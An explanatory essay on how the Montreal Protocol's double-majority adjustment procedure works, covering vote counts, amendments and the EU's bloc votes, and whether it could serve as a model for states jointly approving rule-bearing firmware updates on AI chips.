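# The Montreal Protocol's double-majority adjustments as a model for changing AI chip rules

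## The ozone treaty and AI chips that accept rule updates

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a treaty that limits how much of certain industrial chemicals its members may make and use. Most of these chemicals destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Members can tighten an existing limit by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it.

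Some researchers have proposed AI chips that carry rules about their own use, which could be changed after the chips leave the factory. If several states had to agree on each change, they would need a procedure for agreeing. The ozone treaty has one that its members have used for decades.

### What the Montreal Protocol controls

In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could thin the ozone layer and so cause more skin cancers and cataracts. Governments responded in 1985 with the Vienna Convention, which provides for monitoring and research but requires no cuts, according to *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), a report by IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which does require cuts, on 16 September 1987, and it took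 effect on 1 January 1989.

The limits apply to production and consumption, which Article 1 of the Montreal Protocol defines narrowly. A country's production is the amount it makes, minus what it destroys by approved methods and what its factories use up entirely as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals). Its consumption is production plus imports minus exports, regardless of how much of the chemical people there use that year. For example, a hypothetical country that makes 100 tonnes of a listed chemical, destroys 5 and uses 15 as feedstock has a production of 80 tonnes. If it also imports 30 tonnes and exports 20, its consumption is 90 tonnes.

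Some chemicals damage the ozone layer more than others, so each country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by that chemical's ozone-depleting potential, then adds up the results for each group of chemicals. A tonne of a chemical with a potential of 0.1 counts as 100 kilograms. The limit applies to the group's total, so a country can make more of one chemical if it makes less of another in the same group.

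"Consumption" is therefore closer to a trade statistic than to a measure of use. The gas inside a finished refrigerator does not count, and recycled gas does not count as production. A government can therefore calculate its consumption largely from factory and customs records, and it must send its data to the treaty's secretariat every year.

The treaty's annexes list the chemicals it controls, including CFCs, halons (used to fight fires), the fumigant methyl bromide, and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that industry adopted as a temporary replacement for CFCs. Since 2019 the treaty has also controlled hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone but trap a great deal of heat, so countries count them by their warming effect rather than their effect on ozone.

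Each group of chemicals has a baseline and a timetable. Developed countries had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it to a quarter of that level by 1994 and end it by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential. The treaty also restricts trade in the listed chemicals with states that have not accepted the controls.

### Developing and developed parties

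A party is a state, or the European Union, that has accepted the treaty as binding. The Montreal Protocol's 198 parties are all the members of the United Nations, plus the Cook Islands, Niue, the Holy See, Palestine and the EU.

Article 5 of the treaty divides these parties into developing and developed. A party counts as developing if it is a developing country and its yearly consumption of the CFCs and halons on the original list was below 0.3 kilograms a head, either when the treaty took effect for it or at some time before 1999. For a country of 50 million people, the limit was 15,000 weighted tonnes a year. All other parties count as developed. Roughly three in four parties are in the developing class, including China.

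The number in this test is exact, but the wording is less so because the treaty's list of definitions doesn't include "developing country". A party's classification can become a matter for diplomacy. IISD reports that delegates at the November 2025 meeting postponed for a year the question of whether to classify the State of Palestine as an Article 5 party, while the United States and Israel restated their reservations.

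Developing parties get more time to comply. Their deadline for phasing out CFCs was 2010 instead of 1996. For HFCs, developed parties on the standard timetable must come down to 15 percent of their baseline by 2036. Developing parties are split into two groups with different schedules. One group, which includes China, Brazil and South Africa, has until 2045 to reach 20 percent. The other, which includes India and several Gulf states, has until 2047 to reach 15 percent.

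Developing parties also get money from a Multilateral Fund, which covers the agreed extra costs of complying. Developed parties pay into the fund in shares based on the United Nations' scale for its own dues, and a committee with seven members from each class runs it. Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, the developing parties' capacity to meet their obligations "will depend upon" this finance and on the transfer of technology.

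The parties refill the fund every three years, most recently at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that the parties approved $695 million. That is little more than half of the panel's low estimate and well below the nearly $1 billion they agreed to in 2023.

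### The Meeting of the Parties

The treaty's governing body, the Meeting of the Parties, meets once a year. It reviews how well the treaty is working, sets the budget, decides whether to change the limits on chemicals already listed, and considers amendments to the treaty itself. The parties must reassess the controls at least every four years, using evidence from panels of scientists, engineers and economists.

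Much of the work under the Montreal Protocol is routine. The 2025 meeting in Nairobi drew 619 participants and lasted five days. Delegates adopted 20 decisions, including a budget of about $5.9 million for 2026. They postponed others, including one on chemicals used as feedstock. The closing session ran late into the night because of a dispute over who should represent Eastern Europe on the committee that examines possible breaches.

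The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the tenth anniversary of the HFC controls, reports that almost all parties have met their initial HFC targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Such totals depend heavily on what governments report. For HFC-23, IISD describes a gap of 9.6 to 13.3 thousand tonnes between the emissions that reports and estimates account for and the larger emissions that scientists infer from measurements of the air. Experts told the 2025 meeting that they still could not explain most of it. The parties can at least debate such a gap in a forum that all of them attend.

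### AI chips and signed firmware

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models, mostly enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Nvidia's H100, a well-known example, has 80 billion transistors. Companies that train the most capable models install thousands of these chips in data centres, and only a few firms can design or manufacture them. For these reasons, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part study of chip-based guarantees, regard the chips as a natural place to attach promises about AI development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, that sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and that engineers can count a chip's calculations. Little of this is possible with an algorithm, which is small enough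 to send by email.

A chip's behavior depends partly on its circuits, which nobody can alter after manufacture, and partly on its firmware, the low-level code that manages its basic functions. An AI accelerator usually has several pieces of firmware in different components. Manufacturers replace firmware after sale to fix faults. Because intruders could also try to replace it, many devices run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature.

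The check relies on two numbers, a signing key that the manufacturer keeps secret and a public key stored in every chip. For each new version of the firmware, engineers use the signing key to compute a signature, a long number that matches only that version. Before running the firmware, the chip uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the code. If anyone has changed even one character of the code, the test fails and the firmware does not run. The public key can be used to test a signature but not to produce one, so prying a chip open to read it does not help an owner write firmware that the chip will accept.

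Many devices add rollback protection. The chip stores a version number in secure memory and rejects firmware with a lower one, so its owner cannot go back to an earlier version. Neither signature checks nor rollback protection is perfect. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone with physical access disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, which makes an unprotected chip accept unauthorised code. Anyone relying on signed firmware to stop a government rather than a hobbyist also has to protect the hardware.

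### Rules inside the chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that reports on the chip's use or limits it. A simple one shows where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, could require some such check for advanced chips sold abroad, to catch smuggling to China. Inspections or company statements might also satisfy it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that senators might add to the annual defence act. The US semiconductor industry's association calls its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially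 infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. If the bill passes, the US Department of Commerce will decide the details (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026), and no other country will have a vote.

Other mechanisms limit what the chip can do. Ansari describes a design in which small security circuits hold an allowance that shrinks with every authorised calculation. A related idea is the offline licence, a signed permit that the chip needs to keep working. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of controls for international AI agreements, compares eight earlier works and finds licensing through firmware in three of them.

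These limits are further from use than location checks, and Ansari considers the mechanisms that a treaty would need most to be the least mature. The H100 already has counters that track its calculations, but Nvidia built them for debugging. They are accessible through firmware interfaces, so they would offer weak protection against a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

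If the engineering succeeds, the rules will be lines of firmware, and the chip will run only firmware with the right signature. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the same study, therefore treat firmware updates and rule changes as the same thing. One of their examples is a chip that will not train a model above a certain size unless the model has passed safety checks. Suppose version 7 of the firmware contains this rule and version 8 halves the size threshold. The chip's owner may dislike version 8, and the owner's government may have denounced it, but neither can write a version 9 that the chip will run, because neither can sign it. Refusing to install version 8 would help only briefly if, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, each version expires after a few months and the chip then locks. Approving updates to such a chip therefore means making its rules.

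The companies that make the chips and their components currently control firmware signing. No international body controls AI chip firmware, and no treaty provides for one. Ansari finds that international proposals for controlling AI through computing power are still ideas or at an early stage of negotiation, and Aarne and Petrie write that some international body or forum "would eventually need to be created" before states could trust a shared design. The Montreal Protocol is law in force for 198 parties, while its counterpart for AI chips is still a proposal.

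The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They have since agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment does not cover chip firmware.

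If states ever shared control of the signing keys, they would need a way to approve updates that some of them oppose. The ozone treaty deals with objections by counting the votes of developing and developed countries separately. Could a similar vote by two classes of states change chip rules for all of them?

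## What can be changed by adjustment and what needs an amendment

The parties to the ozone treaty can change the limits on a chemical it already controls by majority vote. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds all parties. To control a new chemical or alter the treaty's institutions, they need an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. Ratification, a state's formal acceptance of a treaty or amendment, often requires a parliament's approval.

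A chip treaty that copied the ozone procedure would need a similar rule for which changes can be made by adjustment and which need an amendment. The ozone parties set their rule in 1987 and have since changed it.

### The steps of Article 2(9)

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out the procedure for adjustments, which begins with the regular expert assessments that Article 6 requires. The parties must base an adjustment on these assessments, but Article 2(9) does not oblige them to follow the experts' advice or assign anyone to check that a decision is based on the assessments. In 1997 the parties wrote in each of their three adjustment decisions that they were acting "on the basis of the assessments" (United Nations, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1997).

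The treaty's secretariat must send any proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, which gives governments time to consult their industries. Article 2(9) does not require the final wording to match the proposal, so delegates can still bargain at the meeting.

At the meeting, the parties must "make every effort" to reach consensus, meaning that nobody formally objects. They may vote only "as a last resort", after exhausting those efforts. The treaty doesn't define when efforts are exhausted, for example by setting a minimum number of days or failed drafts. An adjustment put to a vote needs two-thirds of the votes overall and a majority in each class.

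The UN Secretary-General is the Montreal Protocol's depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records and notifies the parties of changes, including adopted adjustments. States do not have to sign or ratify an adjustment. It becomes binding six months after the date of the depositary's notice, unless the parties chose another date in their decision.

An adjustment normally takes more than a year to go from proposal to law, because it requires six months' notice before the meeting and takes effect six months after it. The parties could shorten the second period, because the treaty sets no minimum for it. A year is quick for a treaty, but slow for rules on chips whose firmware expires every few months, as in Aarne and Petrie's scheme.

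### What the parties can adjust

Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust the "scope, amount and timing" of limits on production and consumption. In 1990, for example, they required developed countries to end CFC consumption by 2000, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Two years later they moved the date to 1996.

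The parties can also adjust a chemical's ozone-depleting potential. In 1995 they lowered that of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* in the IEADB, a database of environmental treaties. This made little practical difference to the limit, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group and its limit is a percentage of past use. The lower number reduces the calculated figures for past and current use by the same proportion.

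When a limit covers a group of chemicals, changing one chemical's ozone-depleting potential can change how much a country may produce. Suppose a country's baseline was 100 tonnes each of chemicals A and B, with potentials of 1.0 and 0.5. Its baseline is 150 weighted tonnes, and a 50 percent limit allows it 75. If it has given up A, it can make 150 tonnes of B. If the parties then raise B's potential to 1.0 and recalculate the baseline, the baseline becomes 200 weighted tonnes and the limit becomes 100. The country can now make only 100 tonnes of B, a third less than before, although the limit is still 50 percent of the baseline.

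The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which brought HFCs into the treaty, added global warming potentials to the values the parties can adjust. These measure how much heat a chemical traps compared with carbon dioxide. Some HCFCs still have no listed figure and count as zero until the parties supply one through Article 2(9), according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

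Adjustments can also set terms for only one class of parties. In 1997 the parties gave developing countries a separate baseline for producing CFCs and halons, set at the lower of their average production in 1995–1997 and 0.3 kilograms per person. They also set dates for developing countries to cut and then end their use of methyl bromide. Developed countries took part in both decisions, although neither applied to them.

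### Whether an adjustment can loosen a limit

The parties have mostly used adjustments to tighten limits, but the text appears to permit loosening them too. Article 2(9) covers "adjustments and reductions", and the word "adjustments" would be unnecessary if every adjustment had to be a reduction. The article also doesn't prohibit raising a limit.

A state that opposed a large increase could still make a respectable legal argument. The treaty's preamble names eliminating these chemicals as the ultimate objective, and the parties must base their decision on the expert assessments. An increase that the assessments did not support would be hard to reconcile with either.

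The parties loosened the treaty slightly at Quito in 2018 by adding an exemption to the final phase-out of HCFCs. The adjustment kept the general limit at zero but lets the parties permit production or consumption for uses they agree are essential. The Ozone Secretariat reproduces the text in *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*.

The 1990 adjustments kept the annual limit on countries' CFC consumption at 100 percent of their 1986 level between July 1991 and December 1992. The limit is easy to misread because it was written as 150 percent for the whole 18-month period.

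Changing a warming potential could loosen a limit less visibly. For a developed country on the standard timetable, the HFC baseline includes 15 percent of its old HCFC baseline, measured by warming effect. If the parties raised the warming potential assigned to an HCFC that the country used to consume, its HFC baseline would rise and it could consume more HFCs.

Article 2(11) allows any party to take stricter measures than the treaty requires. A government that opposes a looser limit can therefore keep the old one at home, but a government that opposes a tighter limit cannot.

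### What needs an amendment

Under Article 2(10), the parties must use the amendment procedure of the Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, to add or remove a chemical. If consensus fails, they can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote. The main difference from an adjustment is that an amendment takes effect only after enough parties have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify it.

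The line between adjustments and amendments was less clear in 1987. Under the original treaty, a decision to add a chemical would "become effective" if two-thirds of the parties voting accepted it. The parties deleted that provision through the London Amendment of 1990; the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the old and new texts together. Adding a chemical has since required an amendment, which countries must ratify. For example, the parties added bromochloromethane through the Beijing Amendment of 1999.

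The parties also need an amendment to create new institutions, which are not on the list in Article 2(9), or to change the rule for voting on adjustments. The London Amendment wrote the Multilateral Fund into the treaty and changed the voting rule. Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed parties.

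Because the voting rule was changed by amendment, the old rule lapsed only for parties that had ratified the London Amendment, and just 65 had done so by the end of July 1993. If a disputed adjustment had gone to a vote before the other parties ratified, they might all first have had to argue about which rule applied. By December 2014 all 197 parties had ratified the London Amendment and the three that followed it, according to *蒙特婁議定出締約國名單Status of Ratification* (2014), a Taiwanese government copy of the UN's ratification table.

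### How long each route takes

The meetings of 1990, 1992 and 1997 each adopted both adjustments and an amendment, so the dates for the two are easy to compare. The table also includes the Kigali Amendment and the Quito adjustments.

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect | Time from adoption | Amendment took effect | Time from adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 months | 10 August 1992 | 25 months |
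| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 months | 14 June 1994 | 19 months |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 5 June 1998 | 9 months | 10 November 1999 | 26 months |
| Kigali, October 2016 | none adopted | – | 1 January 2019 | 27 months |
| Quito, November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 7 months | none adopted | – |

The adjustments from the first three meetings took an average of about nine months to take effect, and the amendments took about 23. Six of the nine months are the standard waiting period. Most of the rest passes before the depositary sends the notice, which the treaty requires it to do "forthwith". The depositary took 79 days to send it in 1997 and, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), 42 days in 2018.

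An amendment's start date depends on how quickly governments ratify it. The depositary's 1997 notice covered both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments would take effect six months later without further action. The amendment would take effect on 1 January 1999 if at least twenty parties had ratified it by then, and otherwise ninety days after the twentieth ratification. The twentieth ratification came late, so the amendment took effect ten months after its target date. The Copenhagen Amendment had missed its target by more than five months.

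These dates understate the difference, because an amendment that has taken effect may bind only a small minority of parties. The 1997 adjustments applied to every party from June 1998. The amendment from the same meeting needed only twenty ratifications to take effect, and it bound each other party only once that party ratified it. The Ozone Secretariat's list of decisions shows that every annual meeting from 1991 to 2014 addressed the ratification of amendments.

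### The Kigali Amendment

Adding HFCs required an amendment because they were on none of the treaty's lists. It also stretched the treaty's purpose, since HFCs are harmless to ozone. The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat justifies the addition legally by citing the Vienna Convention's duty to protect health and the environment, including from climate changes that affect the ozone layer.

Negotiations on the HFC amendment took seven years and ended on 15 October 2016. By then HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, fast enough to double in roughly five to seven years, so the delay was harmful. Ratification rules explain only part of the delay, because the parties were negotiating new obligations for an entire class of chemicals, which would have taken time under any procedure.

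Besides listing HFCs in a new annex, the Kigali Amendment added an article setting their limits, a method of counting them by warming effect, and new duties to license trade and report data. A state could ratify it only if it had already ratified the Beijing Amendment or did so at the same time. The required twenty parties had ratified more than a year before the planned start, so the amendment took effect in January 2019 because negotiators had chosen that date, not because ratification was slow.

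By October 2026, 175 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, representing more than 92 percent of the world's population. The other 23 have no HFC limits under the treaty. They face some pressure to join, because from 2033 the amendment's parties must ban trade in HFCs with states outside it.

Now that HFCs are in the treaty, the parties can change the limits on them by adjustment. The Kigali Amendment expressly makes the developing countries' timetable "subject to any adjustments" under Article 2(9). An adjustment binds all parties, but a state that never ratified the amendment has no HFC limit to adjust, so a tighter limit would presumably not change its obligations. A state therefore has to control new chemicals only if it ratifies the amendment that adds them, but later majorities can then change how strictly it must control them.

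### How unusual the procedure is

In *Treaty amendment procedures*, Bélanger and Morin (2023) examined 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. Fewer than half (335) had rules for their own amendment, and some had several sets. Bélanger and Morin sorted the 491 procedures they found into four types, leaving out two whose wording was unclear.

| Type | Can one state block a change for everyone? | Can one state stay out of a change? | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
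|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Yes | No, but every state must first consent | 34% | 0.87 |
| Soft Veto | Yes, when the parties adopt it | Yes | 20% | 0.62 |
| Soft Majority | No | Yes | 39% | 2.75 |
| Hard Majority | No | Only by leaving the treaty | 6% | 1.40 |

Soft Majority is the most common type and the one that states use most, but it can split a treaty into several versions. Bélanger and Morin give the example of the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, whose parties had added 20 substances to the original 12. Australia had accepted none of the 20, India eight and China 11.

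One suggested way to measure the split an amendment causes is to count the pairs of states left under the old text. Six states form 15 pairs, and if one state stays out of an amendment, the five pairs that include it remain under the old text. The Montreal Protocol's 198 parties form 19,503 pairs. About 22 percent of these include at least one of the 23 parties outside the Kigali Amendment, although those parties are only 12 percent of the membership. An adjustment to a control that every party has accepted causes no such split.

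Only 30 procedures are of the Hard Majority type. In 14 of them, a state that does not accept a change stops being a party. The 2006 International Tropical Timber Agreement works this way and, like the ozone treaty, divides its members into two classes, in this case timber producers and timber consumers. Each class holds 1,000 votes, and an amendment needs the support of both. Members must then ratify the amendment, and those that fail to do so in time drop out of the agreement.

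The other 16 procedures can bind a state that never consented, unless it leaves the whole treaty. Bélanger and Morin found that these generally cover narrow or minor matters. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, for example, two-thirds of the parties can bind the rest only if the amendment creates no new obligations. A few of the 16 procedures could impose serious duties, but their parties have never used those procedures.

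Article 2(9) fits the description of these 16 procedures, but the published paper does not show whether they include it. The paper mentions the Montreal Protocol only as a treaty whose annexes list chemicals. Its full grid counts three procedures in which a majority of those voting decides, no separate acceptance follows and every party is bound. All three are solely for changing annexes. Article 2(9) could be one of them, although it also covers limits in the body of the treaty. The paper may instead leave it out because an adjustment is not formally an amendment.

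The survey shows that states rarely accept a procedure like the ozone treaty's for important rules, but the treaty is an exception. Its parties have adopted adjustments under Article 2(9) at seven meetings, including the ones that set end dates for CFCs.

Unequal power may help explain the rarity. Bélanger and Morin measured inequality as the richest party's share of the members' combined GDP, minus the share it would have if all were equally rich. If the richest of four states has 60 percent of the GDP, the score is 0.60 minus 0.25, or 0.35. Treaties with Hard Veto procedures had the highest median score, and these procedures were more common where the United States or Russia was a party. Bélanger and Morin suggest that a powerful state has more to lose from changes made without its agreement, though their data show only a correlation.

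Hard Majority treaties fit this pattern less well, because their inequality scores somewhat resemble those of Hard Veto treaties. One explanation the paper offers is that a state unable to opt out can still threaten to leave, and that threat carries more weight when the state is powerful.

The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests protects powerful states more openly than the Montreal Protocol does. A majority of its members can pass an amendment that binds the rest, but the original parties have a veto. Bélanger and Morin describe those parties as the only states capable of conducting the banned tests. States that make most of the world's AI chips might ask for the same protection. The largest consumers of CFCs had a weaker form of it in the 1987 consumption test, which they gave up in 1990.

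## How the double majority counts votes

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have always required the support of two-thirds of the parties voting. Under the 1987 rule, the supporters also had to account for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the heaviest users could block a change. The rule agreed in London in 1990 replaced that condition with a majority among developing countries and a majority among developed countries, so either group can block a change, however much its members use.

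### The consumption test of 1987

Suppose a treaty has ten parties. Party A uses 300 tonnes of CFCs a year, party B uses 220, and the other eight use 60 each, for a total of 1,000 tonnes. If A and B oppose a tighter limit and the other eight support it, the proposal has 80 percent of the votes but only 48 percent of the consumption, so it fails. A and B cannot impose a limit by themselves either, because they have 52 percent of the consumption but only two of the ten votes.

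The test compared the supporters' consumption with that of all parties, including any that did not vote. If A and B had not voted, the proposal would have won every vote cast and still failed. A large consumer could therefore block an adjustment without openly opposing it.

The 1987 treaty set an even higher bar for overriding one scheduled cut, which would reduce CFCs to half their 1986 level in mid-1998. An override needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for two-thirds of the consumption. In the ten-party example, A and one small ally could block an override because together they have 36 percent of the consumption. Some copies of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* still print this test in Article 2(4), although the 1990 adjustments replaced the paragraph.

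Rich countries held most of the voting weight. Robert Reinstein negotiated for the United States in 1987 and again in London. In an oral history for ADST, a group that collects American diplomats' recollections, he recalled that industrialised countries then accounted for about 90 percent of consumption. He also recalled that developing countries "basically were absent" from the 1987 talks, although the United States had urged them to come.

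### Why the parties replaced it

By mid-1990 the treaty had 60 parties, which accounted for more than 90 percent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. About a hundred members of the United Nations had still not joined. The head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reminded delegates in London that two of these countries had over a third of the world's people, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). He must have meant China and India. The existing parties badly wanted the remaining countries to join, because those countries could undo the cuts made elsewhere if they built refrigerators with CFCs. But a poor country that joined would have had one vote and, under the consumption test, almost no weight.

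The parties began drafting changes to the treaty in Nairobi in August 1989. They refined the drafts in Geneva that November, and UNEP sent them to all governments on 14 December, just over six months before the London meeting, according to UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1990). By March 1990 the legal drafters had two versions of the voting rule, which appear in UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*. One kept the consumption test and added a requirement for support from two-thirds of the developing parties voting. The other deleted the consumption test, so a change would need only the support of two-thirds of all parties voting.

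UNEP did not identify the governments behind either version. Developing countries seem the most likely source of the first, since it would have given them a veto, and UNEP credits them with proposals on finance and technology at the same session. The London meeting adopted neither version. It dropped the consumption test, as the second version had proposed, and required a simple majority of each class, which gave both a veto. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* contains the final wording.

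The attendance list from London helps explain why developing countries would not have been content with the second version. It includes 53 states and the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner. About 29 of the states were industrialised and 24 were developing, if borderline cases such as South Africa and Singapore are counted as developing. A two-thirds majority of 53 votes is 36, so the 29 industrialised states could have passed an adjustment with the support of only seven developing states, over the objections of the other 17. With the class majorities, they needed the support of 13 developing states.

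Gallagher, an adviser to Australia's youth delegation in London, writes in the legal history *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (1992) that the new rule reflects the treaty's greater concern for developing states with low consumption. The statements made in London support that explanation. One developing country's representative complained that the treaty asked developing countries to keep their production and consumption 70 percent below the level of developed countries. After delegates adopted the amendment, India's representative said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She and China's representative both said they would recommend it to their governments.

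Neither of them singled out the voting rule, and both had other reasons to be pleased. The same amendment created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $240 million if large developing countries joined. China joined in June 1991, which added $40 million, according to Gallagher. The new voting rule was part of this bargain, and the records don't show how much it mattered by itself.

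Developed countries may have given up less than it seems when the double majority replaced the consumption test. They were due to stop using CFCs ten years before developing countries. If the parties had kept the consumption test and applied it to current use, voting weight would have shifted to developing countries as consumption elsewhere fell towards zero, and the last heavy users of CFCs would have held a veto over ending that use. Under the double majority, a majority of developed countries kept its veto even after those countries had stopped using CFCs.

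### The rule in force before ratification

The new voting rule took effect with the rest of the London Amendment on 10 August 1992. The old rule governed every adjustment before then, including those adopted in London alongside the new rule. UNEP later confirmed that the parties had adopted the London adjustments under the versions of paragraphs 4 and 9 of Article 2 then in force, which included the stricter test for CFCs. The meeting adopted them by consensus, so the parties did not have to add up tonnages.

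Both rules were in use until every party had ratified the amendment. Holding two votes could hardly have solved this, since an adjustment binds the members of the original and the amended treaty alike. The safest course in a contested vote would have been to satisfy both rules.

### The count with 197 votes

The treaty has 198 parties but 197 votes, because the EU casts its members' votes and has none of its own. Developing parties hold about 148 votes and developed parties about 49. Reclassifying one country can change a group's majority threshold by one vote.

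If everyone votes, an adjustment needs:

- 132 votes overall, since two-thirds of 197 is 131.3;
- 75 votes from developing parties;
- 25 votes from developed parties.

A proposal that wins the smallest possible majority in each class has only 100 votes, 32 short of the 132 it needs to pass. It needs 107 developing-country votes if it has the minimum of 25 developed-country votes, or 83 if it has all 49.

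The developing parties have 16 more votes than they need for two-thirds. If the rules didn't also require a majority of developed parties (25 votes), the developing parties could set limits for developed countries that every developed country opposed.

The matching requirement for 75 developing votes has no effect when everyone votes, because even a proposal with unanimous support from developed parties needs 83 developing votes to reach two-thirds. More generally, suppose D developing parties and N developed parties vote, and all the developed ones vote yes. The proposal needs 2(D + N)/3 votes in total, so (2D − N)/3 must come from developing parties, which is more than half of D whenever D is more than twice N. In London the two classes were of similar size, so the developing majority mattered. Today D is about three times N, so the double-majority rule mainly protects developed countries,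 although the parties adopted it out of concern for developing ones.

Blocking is also easier for developed parties. Twenty-five of them can stop an adjustment with only 13 percent of the votes. Developing parties acting alone need 66 to keep the votes in favor below the required 132. A mixed group also needs 66, unless it includes 25 developed parties.

No single state can block an adjustment. The United States, China and Tuvalu each have one vote. Under the 1987 rule, a state that used more than half of the chemicals could in principle have vetoed an adjustment alone.

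The rule does not distinguish between countries within a class. In London, Trinidad and Tobago's representative said that small islands and low-lying countries were especially threatened by environmental change, and hoped that decision-making bodies would one day represent their interests explicitly. The double majority puts these countries in the same class as China, India and Saudi Arabia, and they are too few to block an adjustment without allies.

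### The European Union's 27 votes

UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for meetings of the parties* (1989) give an organisation such as the EU, on matters within its powers, one vote for each member state that is a party. The organisation and its member states may not both vote. Article 15 of the Vienna Convention has the same rule.

In 1990 all 12 members of the European Economic Community were parties, and they held 12 of the roughly 29 votes in the developed class. The EU now has 27 of 49, a majority, so it can block any adjustment by itself, although no single member could.

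The EU can also provide the required majority of developed parties on its own. If it voted yes with 105 developing parties, the proposal would have exactly 132 votes and would pass. The other 22 developed parties, among them the United States, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom, could all vote no, along with 43 developing parties, and the adjustment would still bind them. The class majority lets developed countries block an adjustment as a group, but those outside the EU cannot use it this way unless the EU agrees with them.

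Voting as a bloc also hides disagreement among the EU's members. Suppose 17 of them favour an adjustment and ten do not. If they vote separately, the proposal has 17 developed-country votes and needs eight more from outside the EU. If the EU decides to support the proposal and votes for all its members, the proposal has 27 and needs none from outside.

A state that wanted to limit this power could point out that Article 2(9) requires a majority of the "Parties" in each class and does not mention votes. It could argue that the EU counts as only one party when it votes for its members, even though it casts 27 votes. The developed class would then have 23 parties voting, and 12 would be a majority. The EU would have 27 votes towards the two-thirds majority but only one towards the class majority, which seems an odd thing for the parties to have intended. Counting 27 both times is more natural,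 but the wording does not settle the matter.

### Abstention and absence

Each of the three thresholds depends on the number of parties "present and voting". The 1989 draft rules defined these parties as UN bodies usually do, as those that attend and vote yes or no. A party that abstains counts as not voting, so abstaining lowers the number of votes a proposal needs.

| Who votes | Votes cast (developing + developed) | Needed overall | Needed from developing parties | Needed from developed parties |
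|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 148 + 49 | 132 | 75 | 25 |
| Everyone except the EU | 148 + 22 | 114 | 75 | 12 |
| All developed parties, 80 developing parties | 80 + 49 | 86 | 41 | 25 |
| All developing parties, 5 developed parties | 148 + 5 | 102 | 75 | 3 |

If the EU abstains, 11 of the remaining 22 developed parties can block the adjustment, because a tie is not a majority. The majority requirement for developing parties matters again when only 80 of them vote. If every developed party votes for a proposal, it needs just 37 of those 80 votes to reach two-thirds overall, but 41 for a majority of the developing parties voting.

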